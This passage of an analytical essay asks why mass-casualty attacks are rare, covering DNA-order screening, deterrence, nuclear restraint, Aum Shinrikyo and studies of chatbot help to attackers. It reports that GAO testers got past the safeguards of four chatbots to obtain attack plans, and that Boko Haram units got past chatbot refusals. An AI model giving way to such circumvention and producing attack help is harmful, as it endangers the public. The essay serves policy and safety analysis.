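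Controls on biological materials did no better. Many commercial suppliers of made-to-order DNA check orders for sequences that could be dangerous. In October 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested those checks, and 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order they should have questioned. The researchers concluded that nearly all screening practices in use at the time had failed, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center.

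Screening of DNA orders is still mostly voluntary. Gammack, who heads a DNA supplier, complains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a company that skips the checks may win the order. The American rules in force in November 2026 apply only to federally funded science, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates in its strategy *How to secure the DNA supply chain* that about 80% of suppliers would have to screen before the risk fell meaningfully.

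In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set targets for 2030 on that basis. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and each caught 90% of dangerous orders, a supplier picked at random would catch a dangerous order 72% of the time. That is far higher than two in 38, but it holds only if buyers can't tell which suppliers are careless, so they also call for keeping buyers uncertain about this.

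In the newest test, in spring 2026, GAO investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and asked for help planning attacks. They gave two of the chatbots a mass-casualty scenario and the other two a scenario of economic damage. All four resisted at first, but the investigators got past the safeguards every time, and each chatbot produced usable plans in under 12 hours. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, says the information wasn't new, but the chatbots put it together in hours instead of weeks or months.

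OpenAI objected that the investigators had tested an older version of ChatGPT, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026), and Google made the same objection about Gemini. All four companies said their products had improved since the tests. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its newer GPT-6 Astra model the requests that had produced 325 of the responses, and that the model generally refused more of them.

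Newer models may well be harder to fool, but the tested versions were on public sale at the time, so that reply doesn't change what anyone could have got from them that spring. Anthropic, which makes Claude, made the better objection that GAO had not compared the chatbots with an ordinary internet search. Without that comparison, nobody knows how much the chatbots helped. GAO replied that measuring the time saved was outside the scope of its work, so its "weeks or months" is not based on a measurement.

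The investigators also added outside sources and their own experience to the chatbots' plans, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), and GAO accepts that four tests are too few for statistics. Some of the chatbots' answers contained mistakes. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports one company's account that, of more than 300 prompts, about a third led to refusals and another third to something less harmful. Someone also has to carry out the plan. Kevin Walsh, who led the work at GAO, pointed out in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* that a chatbot can't go to the shop for you.

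### What a failed test means

Such a test measures only one layer of defence. Someone who gets a weapon past a checkpoint still has to deal with the crew and passengers, and may have come to an informant's attention months earlier. Someone who receives a suspicious order of DNA still has nearly all the laboratory work to do. The testers also risked nothing if caught and often knew what the screeners were looking for, so an average plotter would do worse.

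But extra layers of defence help a lot only when at least some of them work well by themselves. Suppose an attacker has to pass five independent checks. If each check misses half of all attackers, only 3% get through all five. If each misses 95%, as the airport and DNA checks roughly did, 77% get through.

Screening can also help in ways that tests don't measure. In December 2001 Richard Reid tried to blow up a flight from Paris to Miami with a bomb in his shoe. French officials had found him suspicious and questioned him the day before, but they missed the bomb and let him fly the next day. In a test, that would count as a failure. Strom and colleagues think the one-day delay probably helped to stop the bomb from exploding. Checkpoints also force attackers to use devices they can hide, which are less reliable, and may lead other attackers to choose easier targets.

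The failed tests weaken the argument that strong defences explain the lack of attacks. If nearly every DNA supplier would fill a suspicious order in 2023, then screening can't have prevented biological attacks until then, except by deterring people who believed it worked. The same goes for airport checkpoints in 2015. Something else was keeping attacks rare, possibly a lack of motive, the difficulty of the remaining steps or the police.

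### Al-Qaeda after 2001

Al-Qaeda is the hardest case for the view that mass-casualty attacks are rare because hardly anyone wants them. After September 2001 it said it wanted to kill on that scale again, but it never came close. RANE's analysis attributes this to better defences. Al-Qaeda's operatives had always been sloppy, but in the 1990s they could still succeed because few people were looking for them. After September 2001 every intelligence service and police force was looking, and al-Qaeda failed to carry out a second spectacular attack because it could not get past the new measures.

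Mueller disagreed in a 2006 article in *Foreign Affairs*, arguing that if terrorists were numerous and attacks were easy, someone would have carried one out. He thought the most likely explanation for the absence of attacks was that there were almost no terrorists in the United States and few abroad with the means or the inclination to strike it.

If many capable teams had attempted mass-casualty attacks and police had stopped nearly all of them, there would have been many trials in the United States of trained operatives with money and instructions from abroad. Some teams would also have reached their targets, because police miss some plots. If few teams had made an attempt, there would have been few such trials, and most of those arrested would have been amateurs with no help from al-Qaeda.

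Al-Qaeda seems to have had very few trained operatives inside the United States in the eight years after 2001, even allowing for any the FBI missed. A leaked FBI report from 2005 said the bureau had not identified any true al-Qaeda sleeper agents in the country. Dahl quotes the FBI's director describing Najibullah Zazi, who planned to attack the New York subway in 2009, as the first known case since 2001 of al-Qaeda getting a trained operative into the United States.

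*When "Top Secret America" Could Not Connect the Dots* (Breslow, 2013) describes four cases since 2001, including Reid's, in which attackers evaded the authorities and came close to succeeding. But these attackers were individuals, and none planned an attack on the scale of September 2001. The largest known plot, which British police broke up in 2006, targeted several airliners crossing the Atlantic. It might have killed well over a thousand people, and it shows that Brookings is right to say al-Qaeda had not lost interest in mass-casualty attacks.

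Defences may also have kept al-Qaeda from starting more attempts. The American invasion of Afghanistan destroyed its training camps and drove its leaders into hiding, and arrests removed several of its best planners. This lowered the number of capable people as well as *d*. Nelly Lahoud, who studied the letters that American forces took from Osama bin Laden's house in 2011, concluded that the organisation had lost most of its ability to run attacks abroad soon after 2001, while bin Laden went on planning them. His continued planning suggests that the motive had not faded.

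RANE therefore has the better explanation for al-Qaeda, although the pressure on the group did not make attacks impossible. The plotters of 2006 had got a long way before the police moved in. Mueller is right that there were very few terrorists in the United States, but the defences he thought excessive were part of the reason.

The years from 1993 to 2001 give a rough idea of what happens when defences are weak. In that period, jihadists made three known attempts to kill thousands of people at once. The first, the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, killed six people, far fewer than its planner had hoped. In 1995 the authorities in Manila discovered a plot against a dozen airliners because the plotters had started a fire in their flat. The third attempt, on 11 September 2001, succeeded. At a rate of one success in nine years, we would expect two or three more in the 25 years since, but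 there have been none. This is some evidence that the defences built after 2001 made a difference, but it is weak because the nine years begin and end with an attack and the calculation rests on a single success.

Even then, attempts happened only about once every three years, and nearly all came from one loose network. Most of the hundreds of other groups that Forest considered faced far weaker security than al-Qaeda did after 2001, yet apart from Aum Shinrikyo, hardly any tried to kill thousands of people in a day. The pressure on al-Qaeda can't explain why the others didn't try.

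## Deterrence: defences that work by changing what people choose

Suppose two biologists could each start an epidemic, but neither ever tries. One has no motive to hurt anybody. The other wants to start one, but doesn't try because she expects the police to catch her. Both lower *m*, the share of capable people who make an attempt in a year, and we can't tell them apart from a list of attempts. The police deter the second biologist even though they have never heard of her.

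Some of what looks like scarce motive may therefore be deterrence. The way to separate them is to ask whether a person would act if the defence disappeared. Call the share of capable people who would make an attempt without any defences *u*, and the share of those who go ahead despite the defences *g*. Then

*m* = *u* × *g*

Brian Jenkins's American figures imply about 100 plotters among 60,000 sympathisers, or one in 600. If fear of arrest deterred half of would-be plotters, one sympathiser in 300 would have plotted without it. If it deterred nine in ten, the share would be one in 60, and if it deterred 99 in 100, one in six. The last figure is hard to believe, but we can't rule it out from the number of plots alone.

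No government will suspend its defences for a year to measure *u*, so the closest substitute is a police strike. When Montreal's police went on strike for 16 hours in October 1969, robbers held up banks and crowds looted shops, so the police had evidently been deterring a lot of theft. Nobody attempted a massacre, but that proves little, because a large attack takes longer than 16 hours to prepare. A strike also can't show what would happen if people grew up without police, because some might come to want things they now never consider.

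### Failure, punishment and loss

Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, write the attacker's choice as an inequality. An attack is more likely when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Here *p* is the chance of success as the attacker sees it, *B* is the benefit of success and *C* is the loss from failure. If *B* is four times *C*, the attacker will try only if *p* is above 20%. Someone who doesn't mind failing, so that *C* is zero, will try however small the chance of success.

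A defence can deter by lowering *p*. *Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva, 2006) calls this "deterrence by denial" and distinguishes it from plain defence, which limits the damage if somebody attacks anyway. A strong door can do both, because it stops people who try it and discourages people who see it.

Hijackers seem to have considered their chances of success. Dugan and colleagues found that new hijackings became more frequent after a run of successful ones, but not after a run of attempts in general. The metal detectors and checkpoint police of 1973 deterred hijackers, but an earlier tightening of screening, which passengers would have noticed less, had no clear effect on hijackings of flights from the United States. Deterrence depends on the attacker knowing about the defence, although a hidden defence can still catch an attacker.

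Punishment works by raising *C*, but the attacker has to believe both that an attack will be punished and that holding back will avoid punishment. Trager and Zagorcheva compare deterrence to a bargain for this reason. Someone who expects the army to kill him whatever he does has no reason to restrain himself. They think punishment can't deter a highly motivated group whose wishes are the exact opposite of the state's, because the state has nothing to offer it. For the United States, they place only parts of al-Qaeda's network in this category, because most terrorist groups care more about a local conflict.

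Their example of a successful bargain is the 1996 agreement between Israel and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement. Hezbollah agreed not to attack targets inside Israel, and Israel agreed not to attack Lebanese civilians, though fighting continued in southern Lebanon. The agreement lasted several years but collapsed in the war of July 2006.

Punishment can also backfire. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) reports that after American aircraft bombed Libya in April 1986, attacks on American and British interests jumped for three months and took about a year to return to their earlier average. The economists Efraim Benmelech, Claude Berrebi and Esteban Klor found mixed results when they studied Israel's demolition of Palestinian homes from 2000 to 2005. A one-standard-deviation increase in demolitions of attackers' family homes was associated with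 11.7% fewer suicide attacks, while the same increase in demolitions that Israel chose by location was associated with 48.7% more.

Attackers can also lose things that no government threatens to take, such as their neighbours' respect or, as Forest pointed out, their followers' support. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026) argues that even Islamic State would not want a disease to spread among its own constituents. Under the counterfactual test, this restraint counts mostly as motive rather than defence.

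### Willingness to die

The blogger Kevin Drum argued in *Suicide Is the Gating Item That Prevents Most Cases of Small-Scale Terror* (Mother Jones, 2016) that terrorism is limited by a shortage of people willing to die or spend the rest of their lives in prison for their cause. He wrote this after a gunman killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando. Weapons were easy to buy in America and crowded places were easy to find, so Drum thought that even a small army of disciplined, suicidal attackers could do enormous damage. No such army existed, and organisations had so few volunteers that they saved them for big operations.

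Drum's explanation combines motive with defence. Attackers die or go to prison largely because armed police turn up, so some people who are unwilling to risk death or prison would presumably attack if they could get away with it. But there may not be many such people. Attacks in which the bombers leave their bombs and walk away, as at the Boston Marathon, are also rare. The animal rights and environmental groups that the authorities failed to foil mostly kept to damaging property.

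If people hold back because they fear death or prison, *g* would be higher for a method the attacker could hope to survive undetected, such as releasing a disease, than for shootings. Attempts could then increase without anyone becoming more hateful.

People who are willing to die can still care about failing. A suicide attacker dies whether or not the attack works, so he goes ahead only if *p* × *B* > *K*, where *p* is the chance of success, *B* is the value he puts on success, and *K* is the value he puts on staying alive. If success is worth four times as much to him as his life, he needs a better than 25% chance. Trager and Zagorcheva argue that such people may be unwilling to begin a long plot that could fail.

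They therefore advise states to threaten punishment for the early stages of a plot. If a plan has a 5% chance of succeeding when it begins and a 50% chance on the eve of the attack, the expected punishment needed to deter someone at the beginning is a tenth of that needed at the end. A large attack also needs financiers, organisers and sometimes a government sponsor, and many of these people are less committed than the bomber. Threats can deter a financier who is unwilling to die for the cause. This protection disappears when one person can do everything alone.

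Deterrence can also make a threat look smaller than it is. A group that fears retaliation may stop making small attacks while it builds the ability to make a much larger one. Trager and Zagorcheva suggest this could be one reason terrorist attacks in the 1990s were fewer but deadlier. They doubt that groups can wait very long, because a plot can leak at any time while they prepare it.

### Where the hijackers went

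The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler studied how other kinds of attack changed when airport screening cut hijackings in 1973 (*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, 1993). They used quarterly counts of international terrorist incidents from 1968 to 1988 and a statistical model in which a change in one kind of attack can affect the others. They found that metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but that kidnappings, hostage sieges and assassinations increased.

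Their later estimates are that hijackings fell by about 12 a quarter, while other hostage-takings rose by about four a quarter, and by five in the longer run. That is three or four new hostage-takings for every ten hijackings prevented. Bocchino, in *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, an article from Enders's university, describes the switch as one for one, a much stronger claim than these figures support. But even a partial switch can do harm. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler report that kidnappings in the 1970s caused more casualties than hijackings did. Attackers also switched targets when the United States fortified its embassies, attacking the buildings less often and diplomats elsewhere more often.

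The evidence is less solid than its fame suggests. Several anti-hijacking measures began within weeks of each other in 1973, which makes the effect of metal detectors hard to isolate, and other kinds of terrorism could have grown for unrelated reasons. In a summary of the research, Public Safety Canada found almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism and described displacement by metal detectors as only possible. Criminologists have also found that blocking one crime doesn't always push offenders into another, and sometimes reduces crime at unguarded targets.

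If the findings are roughly right, the effect of screening depended on what hijackers wanted. Some of those in the data only wanted to reach Cuba. Taking hostages elsewhere would not have got them there, so most of them probably gave up. Groups that wanted ransom, publicity or the release of prisoners could take hostages somewhere else, for example by kidnapping a businessman. Both kinds of hijacker would have hijacked a plane without screening, so screening deterred both, but the groups still wanted hostages afterwards. The counterfactual test therefore has to specify the act, because someone deterred from hijacking a plane may still attack in another way.

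The estimates in the hijacking study by Dugan and colleagues imply that metal detectors and the measures that came with them cut the rate of terrorist hijackings by about 47% and of other hijackings by about 63%. The fall in terrorist hijackings was not statistically significant and could be due to chance, but there were far fewer of these cases, so the result does not show that terrorists ignored the new security. The difference between the two falls could also be due to chance, and the researchers call the support for it weak.

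If attackers switch to easier targets, people deterred by security at airports and government buildings should have attacked unguarded crowds instead, and hardly any did. The expectation of failing at guarded targets therefore can't be deterring many people who would be content to kill by any method. It could still be deterring some who want to kill on a scale that only a well-guarded weapon would allow. Fear of death or prison could be deterring others, because it applies wherever they attack.

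Enders concluded that governments do better by reducing terrorists' money, weapons and recruits than by guarding one kind of target, because terrorists with fewer resources carry out fewer attacks of every kind.

### Why states have not used nuclear weapons

Nine states hold more than 12,200 nuclear warheads, according to *The threat of nuclear weapons is greater than ever* (Evans, 2026). No state has exploded one in war since August 1945. Denial explains very little of this, because most potential targets have no reliable way to stop a nuclear missile. Governments have also been willing to kill on such a scale. American bombers killed around 100,000 people in Tokyo with conventional bombs in one night in March 1945. States have refrained from using nuclear weapons since August 1945 almost entirely by choice, and there are several explanations for that choice.

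The standard defence of this kind is fear of retaliation. Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, says that deterrence makes it hard to imagine a rational decision to start a nuclear war. Fear of retaliation could explain why the United States and the Soviet Union did not use nuclear weapons against each other, since each could destroy the other. It explains less well why nuclear powers did not use them against enemies that had none. The United States accepted defeat in Vietnam without using them, and so did the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Israel did not use them against the Egyptian army that crossed the Suez Canal in 1973. Some of these enemies had nuclear-armed backers who might have responded, but Argentina had none in 1982, and Britain still did not use nuclear weapons against it in the Falklands War.

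The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes such cases to a "nuclear taboo", a moral objection that has made using nuclear weapons almost unthinkable. *The Erosion of the Nuclear Taboo* (E-International Relations, 2022) cites the Falklands War and America's response to the September 2001 attacks as evidence for this view. Woolf's *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition* (2026) traces the taboo to memories of Hiroshima and to the atmospheric tests of the 1950s and 1960s. But the public's objection may be shallow. In a survey experiment that Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, most American respondents approved of a nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers.

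The economist Thomas Schelling argued that the tradition of not using nuclear weapons had become valuable in itself and that governments should work to preserve it. A leader who broke it would make the next use easier and anger allies. In his Nobel speech, Schelling identified the Korean War as the first occasion when the weapons might have been used again. Britain's prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to beg President Truman not to use them.

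Leaders may also have seen little to gain from using nuclear weapons, which are poor weapons against guerrillas and no use for retaking islands that a state wants its people to live on. John Mueller, who thinks there are few terrorist attacks because there are few terrorists, similarly argued in 1988 that the great powers had no desire for another world war, so nuclear weapons made little difference to the peace.

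Luck may also help explain why there has been no nuclear war. In 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within ten years a "mathematical certainty" unless the powers cut their arsenals. In his lecture *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), Schelling called its absence a stunning achievement or, if not that, stunning good fortune. President Kennedy guessed that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had a one in three chance of ending in nuclear war, and one such narrow escape doesn't show that restraint is strong.

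The counterfactual test helps a little here. The only two nuclear attacks happened when nobody could retaliate and American leaders expected to gain from them. The United States kept its nuclear monopoly until 1949 but did not use the weapons again, so the absence of retaliation is not enough to make a state attack. Bunn lists circumstances in which leaders might still think they would gain from using nuclear weapons, such as a war against a non-nuclear state without a nuclear ally. He reports that in 2022 American agencies put the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons at 50% if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. Ukraine never got that far, but the estimate suggests that those agencies did not expect moral restraint to hold if the Kremlin faced a serious enough loss.

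The most plausible explanation is that leaders have seldom had a strong reason to use nuclear weapons, and that the threat of retaliation and the taboo against using them have made leaders need a stronger one. It is uncertain how long this will last. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, and Woolf thinks the system of restraint is under strain.

A state is also unusually easy to threaten, because it has cities, an economy and leaders who want to stay in power. A lone attacker or a misaligned AI may have none of these. Only the expectation of failure can deter an attacker with nothing to lose, who may still not want to waste an attempt. Even then, the attacker may only wait or choose a different target. The table shows which defences would still stop such an attacker and what each adds against one with something to lose.

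| Defence | Does it stop an attacker who fears nothing? | What it adds against one with something to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Guards, locks and strong doors | Yes, if they hold | Arrest or death looks likely |
| Screening of passengers and of orders for dangerous materials | Yes, when it detects the threat | Can deter even when it detects little, as long as people believe in it |
| Surveillance, informers and arrests | Yes, if police find the plot in time | Fear of arrest discourages plotting and recruiting |
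| Cutting off money, weapons and materials | Yes, if the attacker can't replace them | Frightens suppliers and financiers |
| Vaccines, medicines and emergency care | No, but they reduce the deaths | The attack seems less worth the risk |
| Prison sentences | No, though prison can prevent a second attack | Failure costs more |
| Threats of military retaliation | No | Restrain states, their clients and groups that hold territory |
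| The prospect of losing a career, family or supporters | No | Restrains people and groups who value them |
| Treaties and moral taboos | No | Breaking them costs allies and reputation |

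## Technical and organisational difficulty as a third explanation

Threats can't stop an attacker who has nothing to lose, but such a person may still be unable to make a weapon work. Attackers face the same problems as legitimate chemists and small businesses. Experiments fail, equipment breaks, partners quarrel, and the only member with a necessary skill falls out with the group's leader.

Difficulty also differs from motive and defence in that it mostly falls over time, because better equipment, teaching and software make most technical work easier, whatever its purpose. By contrast, a war or a magazine article can increase motive, and governments can strengthen defences.

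### Mistaking difficulty for motive or defence

Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out a certain kind of mass-casualty attack (all the numbers here are invented). Of these, 900 look into it, decide it is too difficult for them and drop the idea. The other 100 start preparing. Police arrest 60 of them, and of the 40 they miss, 39 fail and one succeeds.

An analyst who ignores technical and organisational difficulty would underestimate how many people want an attack and overestimate how many attacks the police prevent. Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out an attack, but 900 find it too difficult and give up without leaving a trace. The police arrest 60 of the remaining 100, and only one of the 40 they miss succeeds. The analyst would see only the 100 plotters and assume that nobody else wanted an attack. The analyst would also credit the police with preventing 60 attacks, but if the arrested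 plotters were no more able than those the police missed, the arrests prevented only one or two.

Difficulty and motive aren't always easy to separate, because some of the 900 would have gone ahead if they had wanted the attack more.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is the best evidence for the difficulty explanation because it had nearly everything else an attack needs. It began in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio in Tokyo. Its founder, who took the name Shoko Asahara, first predicted an apocalypse that his followers would avert. He later taught that the apocalypse was certain and only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, traces the last change to the 1990 parliamentary elections, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes.

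By then its leaders had already killed people. In 1988 a follower drowned by accident during a ritual, and the leaders secretly burned his body. The next year they killed the follower's best friend, who was trying to leave, and then a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and their one-year-old son. About a dozen senior members carried out the crimes themselves, which made it hard for any of them to leave.

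Followers donated hundreds of millions of dollars to the cult. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. It bought a surplus military helicopter, and land in Australia where it hoped to mine uranium. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

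Between 1990 and 1993 the cult Aum Shinrikyo tried repeatedly to cause mass illness in and around Tokyo, but no one is known to have fallen ill. One member slipped into a tank of the material the cult had produced and nearly drowned, but did not become sick. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, eventually decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

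The cult did kill people with chemical weapons. In June 1994 it released a nerve agent in Matsumoto, killing eight people. In March 1995 it used the same agent on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and severely injuring about 50. The cult wanted to start the apocalypse and had spent five years and millions of dollars on these weapons, but its two main attacks killed 22 people in total.

Japanese investigators concentrated on the chemical programme because it had caused the deaths. Apparently nobody questioned the members in detail about the biological programme until years later, when a team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, interviewed them, some on death row. In *Aum Shinrikyo*, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) attribute much of the biological programme's failure to secrecy, poor management and know-how that members did not share.

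Secrecy limited the work to the few people the leaders trusted, who were not always the best qualified. The virologist had little practical experience with the kind of organism he was working on, and the cult could not openly recruit someone who had it. This kind of know-how is hard to get from books because people learn it by working beside someone who already has it. Asahara also started and dropped projects on a whim. While some members worked on real weapons, others went to an archive in Serbia to look for the inventor Nikola Tesla's writings on earthquake machines. Because Asahara was their guru, his followers were unlikely to tell him when a plan wasn't working.

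Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the Danzig study, thinks there were more than enough reasons for the biological programme to fail. The cult probably never obtained a dangerous organism, and if it had, it would probably have struggled at every later stage. If a project has four stages and a group has a 20% chance of getting through each one, its chance of finishing is 1 in 625. If somebody solves one stage for the group, that chance rises only to 1 in 125, so help with a single stage may not achieve much.

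The police did little to stop the cult beforehand. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of its buildings, and officers took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. After the Matsumoto attack, police suspected a local man whose wife was in a coma from the gas. If defences were the main reason mass-casualty attacks are rare, they should have caught a group with thousands of members, a history of murder and a five-year weapons programme. Instead, most of its attempts got past the defences and failed anyway, as the difficulty explanation predicts.

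Defences did have some effect, partly by accident. In 1990 police arrested three of the cult's leaders for buying land fraudulently, without knowing that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on it. The cult expected a raid, so it dismantled its weapons facilities and did not resume its biological work until 1992. In January 1995, after a newspaper reported traces of nerve agent near its compound, the cult destroyed most of its stock. It then prepared the subway attack in a few days because it expected another raid. With more time, it would probably have killed more people.

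The secrecy that hampered the cult was partly due to fear of the police. A group with no fear of arrest could have hired experts and asked outsiders for advice. Bleek reports that the cult avoided legitimate suppliers in case investigators traced an attack back to it. So some of what looks like difficulty is an effect of defence, even when the police are not watching the group.

Danzig and colleagues don't find the Aum cult's failures reassuring. They compare the risk from such groups to Russian roulette, in which surviving several pulls of the trigger doesn't make the gun safe. After repeated failures, the cult kept trying new methods until one killed people.

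Aum's failures can't explain why so few other groups have tried. Bleek knows of only one comparable biological effort outside governments, the anthrax letters. Either very few people shared Aum's aims, or the difficulty deterred others who shared them from trying.

### Al-Qaeda, Islamic State and crude weapons

The difficulty of making nuclear and biological weapons did not deter al-Qaeda from pursuing them. *Low-Tech Terrorism* (Hoffman, 2014) dates the group's reported interest in nuclear weapons to 1992, four years after its founding, and describes two failed attempts to buy uranium. In an April 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the group, set out plans for a biological weapons programme and remarked that al-Qaeda had noticed such weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Shoko Asahara, the leader of Aum Shinrikyo, had concluded that similar warnings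 were a trick. How difficult a weapon seems to make can therefore affect how many people try, whatever the real difficulty is.

To develop biological weapons, al-Qaeda recruited a Malaysian microbiologist who had studied in California. Hoffman reports that experts think the group was still at least two or three years from a usable weapon in September 2001. Difficulty had slowed the programme, but the American invasion of Afghanistan ended it before anyone could find out whether it would have succeeded.

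In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, partly because it feared Saddam Hussein would give terrorists weapons of mass destruction. Terrorists have since used only crude unconventional weapons. From late 2006 to mid-2007, al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq added a common industrial chemical to a series of bombs. Charles Faddis, who ran the CIA's operations against the bombers, recalled that the blasts killed people but the chemical did not.

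Islamic State is a better test, because for several years it had little to fear from the police. At its height it had about 30,000 fighters and ruled more people than live in New York City, all of whom it could tax. Between 2015 and 2017 it made a much weaker version of a chemical weapon that armies had used in the First World War. Its chemical weapons were not much more sophisticated than those of its predecessor in Iraq. It was under heavy air attack for most of that time, which would hamper any weapons programme, so defence explains some of the failure, but a lack of money or willingness to kill does not.

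Police arrested the suspects in smaller plots to make a poison in Britain in 2003, Germany in 2018 and India in 2025, and no attack took place. The arrests probably saved few lives, though, because terrorists who have tried to use that poison have almost always failed.

Simpler weapons have killed far more people than unconventional ones. The Orlando gunman had no training from any terrorist group, but his attack was about ten times as deadly as the anthrax letters. An attacker therefore has little reason to struggle with an unconventional weapon unless they want to kill thousands of people rather than dozens. The difficulty of using such weapons pushes killers towards guns, bombs and vehicles, which limit how many people one attacker can kill.

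### Novices in a laboratory

If mass-casualty attacks are rare because they are difficult, cheap expert help should lead to more successful attacks. Chatbots now offer such help to almost anyone. In spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, according to Transformer.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such models help beginners do real laboratory work. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned half to use the internet without AI and half to use the internet plus the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including o3.

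The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They worked with a harmless virus and attempted five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, so safeguards can't explain the results.

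The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. But 69% of AI users succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the others, and on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of AI users completed the step. AI users' opinion of the chatbots fell as the weeks passed, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

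With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for about 19% of people to complete the core tasks without AI and 40% with it. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the success rate the trial found without AI, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is a modest benefit, but the result is compatible with no benefit.

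The low success rate in both groups is stronger evidence that the work is difficult than the comparison between them. More than nine in ten participants failed, even though they had a free laboratory, the right materials in stock and eight weeks of paid time. An attacker would have to arrange all of that in secret and then complete the whole project, including the parts that the trial simplified or left out.

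On the other hand, the participants had no strong reason to succeed and had to stop after eight weeks, while Aum kept trying for years. The trial also left out trained biologists. Beginners often couldn't tell when a chatbot was wrong, but an expert would be much better at it. The results are therefore a poor guide to how much AI would help an aggrieved virologist, the kind of attacker many biosecurity experts worry about.

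### What attackers have asked chatbots for

Real attackers provide a different kind of evidence because they choose what to ask a chatbot for. *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, counts 12 incidents in which attackers or plotters had help from a chatbot. Nearly all date from 2025 or later. The 12 incidents killed 12 people in total, an average of one death per incident, which is lower than the average for terrorist attacks in general.

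The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) reports that Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit, has a broader list of 30 cases with more than 70 deaths. The list includes the car bomb that killed at least a dozen people near the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025. An engineer in the group behind that attack had used ChatGPT and YouTube for research. The bomb killed about as many people as all of ICCT's incidents combined, so the totals depend heavily on which cases a researcher counts as assisted.

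Both totals are small compared with the 5,582 deaths from terrorism in 2025. They also don't measure how many people died because of AI, since some of the attackers would have found the same information elsewhere and killed just as many people.

The attackers mostly used AI help for familiar kinds of violence. *Overlooking the obvious*, an opinion article in Breaking Defense, cites a man who blew up a truck in Las Vegas in January 2025 and a Canadian school shooter who allegedly consulted ChatGPT before an attack in February 2026. Even the Palm Springs bomber, who wanted all life to end, asked a chatbot about explosives, according to investigators.

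Lists like these probably miss most chatbot use by armed groups in war zones, where police seldom read anyone's chats. Antonia Juelich, a security researcher at Cambridge, studied this use through 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that both of the movement's main factions had set up units to question chatbots and pass the answers to commanders. Foreign jihadists had come to the camps to train these units. The chatbots sometimes refused to answer, but trained users said they could get past the refusals.

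Members asked AI about ordinary fighting, including how to identify captured weapons, how to make their bombs more powerful and why a raid had gone wrong. One recalled sending 200 fighters on an attack and losing 60. With AI's help, he said, the group learned that it sometimes made sense to send only 20. Another told Juelich that trial and error can kill you, but "AI gives you accuracy." Some former members were open to using mass-casualty weapons, but Juelich found that the group still used AI for conventional purposes. Juelich's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Homeland Security Newswire, 2026) says this use dates back to 2023 and has not yet led to a catastrophic attack.

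The interviews are better evidence of what members asked AI for than of how much AI helped them. Juelich did not measure the improvement, and the accounts rely on people's memories. Some of those people also had great faith in the technology. One said the group believed AI "knows everything", according to Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*. In the same article, Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, calls AI a "force multiplier" that is less likely to lead to new kinds of attack.

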